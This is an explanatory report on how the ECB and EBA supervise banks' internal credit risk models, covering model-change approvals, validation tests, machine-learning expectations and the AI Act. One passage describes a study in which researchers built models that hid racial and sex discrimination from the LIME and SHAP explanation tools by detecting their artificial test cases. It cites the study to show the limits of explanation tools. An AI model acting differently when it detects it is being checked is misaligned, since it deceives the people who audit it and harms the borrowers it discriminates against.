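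The safeguard is a floor that keeps risk weights at or above 98% of their current level until the ECB has inspected the new model on site. If a change would lower the weight on €1 billion of loans from 50% to 40%, the bank has to use 49%. At the 8% minimum, its capital requirement then falls from €40 million to €39.2 million rather than to €32 million. The bank gets the other €7.2 million of relief only if the ECB lifts the floor after an investigation.

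When a bank extends a model to more loans, the floor is 100% of the current risk weights. If a bank moves loans from a standardised weight of 100% to a model that gives 60%, it keeps using 100% until the inspection. In cases the ECB calls "sensitive", the ECB can still require an investigation before the bank uses the model at all.

The reform most helps banks whose model changes raise or barely alter their RWA, because they can correct the model quickly and stop using the old one. A bank that hopes for a large cut in RWA gets little of it at first. It may wait a long time for the rest, because the ECB intends to send its inspectors mainly to riskier models, and a good model with a sound improvement may not be among them.

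One risk is that the ECB now relies on the bank's own staff to confirm that a change complies. The ECB answers that TRIM and the EBA's programme for credit models have improved banks' models and control functions. The floor also limits the effect of a mistaken confirmation, since the bank can save only 2% from an unjustified fall in risk weights before an inspection.

But the floor does not prevent an increase that is too small. If a bank repairs a faulty model and the weight rises from 50% to 52% when it should have risen to 60%, the floor of 49% has no effect. The ECB then depends on the bank's validators and its own monitoring to notice the error. The EBA's benchmarking showed that the remaining errors in banks' estimates tend to be underestimates.

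The consultancy KPMG warns that the ECB has not clearly defined "sensitive cases", so supervisory teams keep some discretion over who gets the faster route, especially where a bank's control functions have performed poorly. It also warns that a later inspection could force a bank to reverse a change it is already using. KPMG sells advice to banks preparing for such inspections, but both risks follow from the ECB's description of the procedure.

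Two months after the new procedure started, no figures appear to have been published on how many banks have used it or how often the ECB has applied the exception for sensitive cases.

### A shorter list of material changes

On the day the ECB announced its reform, the EBA published a draft standard that would reduce the number of changes needing permission. The draft keeps the numerical thresholds for changes but makes the list of material changes much shorter. The list would still include fundamental changes to the definition of default, to the design of the model and to the way the bank calculates its estimates, such as a switch from a simple linear model to a neural network. Adding an explanatory variable would normally require only advance notice, unless the change crossed a threshold or fundamentally altered the ranking of borrowers.

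The EBA acknowledges that this means "a higher risk tolerance" for supervisors. It considered relying almost entirely on the thresholds, but estimated that this would have cut the number of changes classed as material by about 70%, and judged the reduction unwarranted. The estimate suggests that only about three in ten material changes had crossed a numerical threshold. The EBA also noted that a change in how a model ranks borrowers may affect RWA only at another stage of the business cycle, so a threshold based on today's impact can miss it.

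For extensions, the draft replaces the test of a 15% fall in risk-weighted assets (RWA) with one based on size. The bank needs permission if the RWA of the added loans equal 15% or more of the RWA the rating system already covers, because a model built for one group of borrowers may work badly for another.

Some of the new criteria give banks considerable discretion. A change in the ranking of borrowers is material if it is "fundamental", but each bank decides how to measure the change and what level counts as fundamental. If one change affects several rating systems, the bank applies the 1.5% threshold to each system separately. A change that cut the group's RWA by 1% through each of two large rating systems would therefore stay below that threshold, even though it cut RWA by 2% in total.

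The EBA sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). In early July the EU's legal database still listed the 2015 version of the regulation as current, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted the draft since. If it has not, banks still classify model changes by the old lists, and many routine changes still need permission, though the ECB now grants it faster.

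### Where the guide is behind

The ECB revised the guide in June 2026 but did not align it with the procedure it had announced three months earlier. The section on changes to credit risk models mentions neither the floor nor the control function's confirmation. In the foreword, the ECB still presents investigations as the way it checks the material changes that banks apply for. It also assumes, in a footnote on impact data, that a bank may still be presenting its assessment of the change while inspectors are on site.

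Other passages need less revision. The ECB still expects the bank to have the new version ready in a test environment when it applies for permission, and to put it into use within three months of receiving permission. Both expectations can remain, because the bank still needs permission before using the new version. The independent report on the model, which a bank must send with its application, is also a natural basis for the new confirmation.

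The EBA's draft would cause a more serious conflict. In the guide, the ECB tells banks not to combine unrelated changes with opposite effects on RWA. Under the draft, a bank that makes different changes to the same rating system at the same time has to assess them as a single change. Read literally, this would let the bank in the earlier example offset its 18% cut with the 6% increase and stay below the 15% threshold. The bank would have to report the effect of each change separately, so the ECB would see the offset, but it could no longer object on the ground given in the guide.

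## How must banks validate their models, and what is added for machine learning?

The ECB expects a bank's validators to test a model before the bank first uses it and every year afterwards. Their work has mattered more since October 2026, when the ECB began to let banks implement many material model changes before it inspects them. The ECB added expectations for models that use machine learning in July 2025.

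### Who does the testing

Developers want their model to pass validation, so the ECB expects banks to keep validators separate from developers. It accepts three arrangements. In the most independent, validators and developers work in separate units that report to different senior managers. A bank may also have two units under the same senior manager, if it meets the extra conditions described earlier, or separate staff within a single unit. The ECB considers the single unit suitable only for small legal entities that are not systemically important, and expects large and complex banks to choose the most independent arrangement. Extensive use of machine learning can also be a reason to choose a more independent arrangement.

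The same principle applies to outside firms. In 2023, German banks objected to the cooling-off period for firms that helped develop a model. The current guide keeps that period, but it lets an outside firm carry out the validation tasks that require access to data pooled by several banks, which addresses much of the objection.

Validators also need their own access to the bank's databases, because developers could otherwise influence the result by choosing the data. For rating systems that the bank classes as material, because they cover a lot of lending or are especially complex or risky, validators should run the most important tests themselves. For other systems, they may take into account tests by the credit risk control unit, which monitors the models' performance during the year.

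### What validators test, and how often

An initial validation covers a new model or a material change to an old one. The annual validation repeats the main tests on recent data. A full validation also re-examines the model's design, and the ECB expects one at least every three years for a material rating system. These are the main tests:

| Test | What validators check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Back-testing | Whether estimates match actual defaults and losses | Every year |
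| Discriminatory power | Whether the model separates riskier borrowers or loans from safer ones | Every year |
| Representativeness | Whether the data behind the model resemble the bank's current borrowers and loans | Every year |
| Overrides | How often, and why, staff replace the model's rating | Every year, but not at initial validation |
| Stability | Whether ratings and estimates shift unexpectedly over time | Every year |
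| Benchmarking | How the estimates compare with outside data | At initial and full validation |

Suppose a grade has a PD of 1% and contains 2,000 borrowers, so the bank expects 20 defaults a year. If borrowers defaulted independently, more than 30 defaults would occur in only about one year in a hundred, so 35 defaults would suggest that the PD is too low. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, and the PD is a long-run average, so 35 defaults in a bad year might be consistent with a correct estimate. The validators have to decide whether the PD is too low or the year was unusually bad.

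A common measure of discriminatory power pairs each borrower who defaulted with each one who didn't, and counts how often the model gave the defaulter the worse rating. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. A bank needs a back-test as well, because halving every PD would make the model fail the back-test but wouldn't change the order of the borrowers, and so wouldn't change the score.

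Benchmarking matters most for loans to large companies and banks, where defaults are too rare for a useful back-test. If a bank has no usable outside data for the comparison, it should provide evidence of this.

Validators also check that the computer code reproduces the documented model exactly. Some banks validate a new model step by step as the developers build it. The ECB warns that this may not be enough, because validators who have approved each step may never challenge the model as a whole. It wants validators to reach an overall conclusion on the model in every case.

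### What happens when a model fails a test

The ECB expects banks to set numerical thresholds for at least back-testing, discriminatory power, overrides and stability. If a result breaches a threshold, the validators investigate further, and the bank recalibrates or changes the model if necessary. The breach must be reported to senior management and the management body (the bank's executive board). A committee or similar body then decides what to do, who will do it and by when. If the validators disagree with the credit risk control unit or the lending departments, the dispute can be escalated to the management body.

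Breaching a threshold does not automatically end a bank's permission to use the model. Banks set their own thresholds, so a bank could avoid breaches by setting them loosely. The ECB asks for statistical tests that are "sufficiently conservative" but gives no figures, so its examiners have to judge the thresholds as well as the results. A bank must notify the ECB of changes to its methods or apply for permission, so it cannot relax them after a bad year without the ECB knowing.

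### What counts as machine learning

The ECB acknowledges that machine learning has no uniform definition and no clear boundary with traditional methods. The guide uses the term for models that are highly complex and hard to explain, and that also have many parameters, can represent highly non-linear relationships or may need large amounts of data. A footnote excludes linear and logistic regression.

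Logistic regression is a long-established way to estimate PDs. The model multiplies each fact about a borrower, such as debt or income, by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With ten facts it has only 11 parameters, ten weights and the constant, and anyone can see from the weights what raises the PD. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees may have thousands of parameters, and the effect of debt may depend on the borrower's age, sector and payment history. It can capture patterns that a regression misses, but nobody can understand it by reading its parameters.

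The ECB scales its expectations to the model's complexity and to the role machine learning plays in it. A bank that uses machine learning only to clean data, or to build a challenger model for comparison, should face lighter demands than one whose ratings depend on it.

### What the ECB adds

According to the ECB's press release of July 2025, the new section is meant to ensure that machine learning models are adequately explainable and that their performance justifies their complexity. The ECB sets no minimum gain in performance. If a complex model ranks 79% of the pairs correctly and a regression 78%, the bank will probably struggle to justify the complex one, but it would have a much better case at 85%. The bank may also count other benefits, such as faster decisions. Each input needs an economic rationale, so a model with 300 inputs requires far more justification than one with ten.

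The CRR requires estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". Where it is hard to see how a model's inputs lead to its output, the ECB expects the bank to use explanation tools, which estimate how much each input contributed. The tools should explain the model as a whole, for instance by showing that debt is the most important factor across all borrowers. They should also explain single predictions, such as why one company received a PD of 4%. The bank must document the tools' weaknesses, and its validators should check at least once a year that the tools are still suitable.

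A bank should also be able to rebuild the model exactly. Many training methods start from random numbers or process the data in batches, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. The ECB therefore expects the bank to store the seeds (the starting values that determine the random numbers) and, in some cases, the exact order of the data. Validators should examine how much the results depend on this randomness. If a borrower's PD is 1% in one run and 2% in the next, the model has a problem that validators could miss if they looked only at average performance.

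The ECB wants everyone who deals with these models, from developers and auditors to loan officers and the management body, to have sufficient knowledge of machine learning. This also applies at each subsidiary that calculates its own capital requirement. For highly complex or self-updating models, internal audit should typically carry out an in-depth review every year. In areas without signs of higher risk, an in-depth review every three years is enough.

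Loan officers should look at the explanation before they override a rating. If staff override a machine learning model's ratings too often, or often for inappropriate reasons, the ECB treats this as a strong sign, rather than just a possible one, that the model is badly designed, and especially that it is too complex. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because staff may also override a good model they don't understand. Few overrides don't prove that a model is good either, since staff may defer to a system they feel unable to question.

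### Models that change themselves

The ECB generally regards a switch from a largely traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning as a material change. The rules on model changes are harder to apply to a model that keeps learning from new data after the bank starts using it, because no one decides on each change.

Suppose such a model updates itself every month, and each update reduces the rating system's RWA by 2%. No single update reaches the thresholds described earlier. But after three months the total reduction is 5.9%, which exceeds the 5% threshold for telling the ECB in advance, and after nine months it is 16.6%, which exceeds the 15% threshold for permission.

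The ECB expects the bank to notice when small updates add up to a material change, and to stop any update that needs permission or advance notice from taking effect automatically. In the example, the bank would have to halt the third update and give two months' notice, so the model could not keep updating itself every month. The bank must also justify using a self-updating model. These conditions make it hard to use models that learn continuously, but few banks seem to want them. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which summarises meetings with 13 banks about credit scoring and fraud detection, found that none allowed self-learning after deployment.

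### Why reusing training data lowers the PD

The ECB also warns about a statistical problem that can unintentionally lower capital requirements. Banks commonly use the same data to train the model that ranks borrowers and then to calculate the default rate in each grade. A flexible model partly memorises its training data, so it places some borrowers in the safest grade because they share accidental features with others who happened not to default. Those features do not predict whether new borrowers will default.

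In an invented example, the safest grade has a default rate of 0.5% in the training data and 1% in new data. If the bank uses the training data to set the PD, the estimate is half what it should be. For the company loan portfolio in the first section, this would cut the capital requirement by about a quarter.

In the riskiest grades, the PD comes out too high, but the two errors do not cancel out. Suppose half of the bank's loans are in the safest grade and half are in a riskier one, whose default rate is 5.5% in the training data and 5% in new data. The average default rate is 3% in both cases. With the same LGD and maturity as before, the correct PDs give risk weights of about 82% and 133%, or 108% on average. The PDs from the training data give 62% and 138%, or 100% on average. The average is lower because risk weights rise steeply with PD when it is low and more slowly when it is higher.

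The ECB expects the bank to assess this bias and deal with it, but does not prescribe a method. The bank could set some borrowers aside for calculating PDs, though it would then have fewer defaults to train the model on. It could also divide the data into ten parts and rate each part with a model trained on the other nine, so that no borrower is rated by a model trained on that borrower's outcome. Logistic regression has the same bias, but it is usually much smaller because there are fewer parameters to fit.

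### How many banks use it for capital

The EBA published a discussion paper on machine learning in IRB models in 2021 and a follow-up report in August 2023. The discussion paper already advised banks to avoid complexity that did not significantly improve predictions. The FBF's reply, *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, says that French banks did not use sophisticated machine learning in their IRB models because it was hard to interpret and implement, and because they did not know whether supervisors would accept it. One bank was considering a method based on many decision trees to predict which defaulted borrowers would recover, because simpler methods had performed poorly.

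Banks use AI widely, but recent surveys contain little information about its use in capital models. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks use some form of AI, including for customer service and summarising documents. Use in lending is much rarer. Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops used AI for credit scoring. These ten made up about 67% of the directly supervised banks that had reported such systems in operation, which implies a total of about 15, out of more than 100 banks that the ECB supervises directly. These credit-scoring systems do not necessarily feed into the capital calculation.

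In spring 2026, the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) asked 85 banks which AI techniques they used for "regulatory credit risk modelling". One possible answer was supervised learning, which means training a model on cases with known outcomes. Logistic regression is also trained this way, so a bank could choose this answer without having any ML-based internal models in the ECB's sense.

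Grant Thornton's *Regulatory Update* found in a UK survey that 6% of firms used machine learning for portfolios with few defaults. This figure is a poor guide to how widely firms use machine learning overall, because such portfolios offer the least data to learn from.

### Do the demands for explanation keep out better models?

If machine learning predicts defaults better, discouraging its use leaves banks with too little capital against some loans and too much against others. The French banks' reply suggests that the need to interpret a model discouraged them from using it. They were also worried about what supervisors would accept, but that worry should have eased since the ECB published its expectations, which it says the industry had asked for.

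Banks may lose less accuracy than expected by using interpretable models. Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, argues that complex models often have little or no advantage when the data consist of well-chosen, meaningful variables. Much of the data in credit models fits this description. Most banks in the ECB workshops that used AI for credit scoring reported better performance and said they could explain the results. But they were assessing their own systems and had no shared understanding of what "explainable" meant.

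The best reason to demand explanations is that defaults take time to appear. A model might rate customers who opened their accounts online as safe because few of them defaulted during a few good years. Back-testing would expose the error only after those customers had started to default, but an expert who saw how heavily the model relied on this input could question it earlier.

This depends on the explanation being right, and the tools are not fully reliable. Suppose a model uses only a company's turnover, which always rises and falls with its number of employees. One version of a popular method for dividing a prediction among the inputs attributes all of it to turnover. Another version accounts for the link between turnover and employee numbers and attributes half to each. Both results are correct under their own definition of a contribution, but a loan officer would get two different explanations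 of the same rating.

Explanations can also be wrong. Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested two widely used tools that explain a model by testing it on slightly altered, artificial cases. They built models that discriminated by race or sex when given real people's data, but not when they detected an artificial case. The tools often attributed the discriminatory decisions to harmless inputs. The experiment shows that a plausible explanation doesn't prove that a model works as described, but it doesn't show how often explanations of ordinary bank models are wrong, because the researchers set out to deceive the tools.

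The ECB partly allows for this by requiring banks to document the tools' weaknesses and check them every year. It also expects explanations to be "robust, accurate and actionable", but there is no agreed way to measure how accurate an explanation of a complex model is. A bank can't compare the explanation with the true reason for a prediction, because these tools are needed only when people can't read that reason directly.

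Explanations therefore seem most valuable for loans to large companies, where defaults are rare and an analyst knows each borrower. For consumer loans, a bank may see thousands of defaults a year, and tests on data from later years provide much stronger evidence than any explanation. The ECB could reasonably accept less explanation for these loans if banks did more testing. Its principle of proportionality may allow this, but the guide ties proportionality to the model's complexity and the role of machine learning, and does not mention the number of defaults.

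### How the AI Act could reach capital models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Under one of its recitals, systems for calculating banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. But the use test requires a bank to use its ratings in lending decisions too, and the ECB warns in a footnote to the guide's foreword that the Act could therefore affect internal models. A machine learning model for mortgages might be exempt when used to calculate capital but high-risk when used to decide who gets a loan. A model used only for lending to companies should not be affected, since the Act's category covers individuals.

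If a bank left the machine learning part out of its lending decisions to avoid the problem, the ECB would expect it to explain why the model was good enough for calculating capital but not for lending. A bank also cannot rely on the guide's exclusion of logistic regression, because the Act has its own definition of AI.

The banks in the ECB workshops were preparing for most of the Act's provisions to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

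The ECB will not check whether banks comply with the Act, because other authorities do that. But it reserves the right to consider risks to a bank from breaking laws other than the banking rules, so it could still consider a breach of the Act when it investigates a model.
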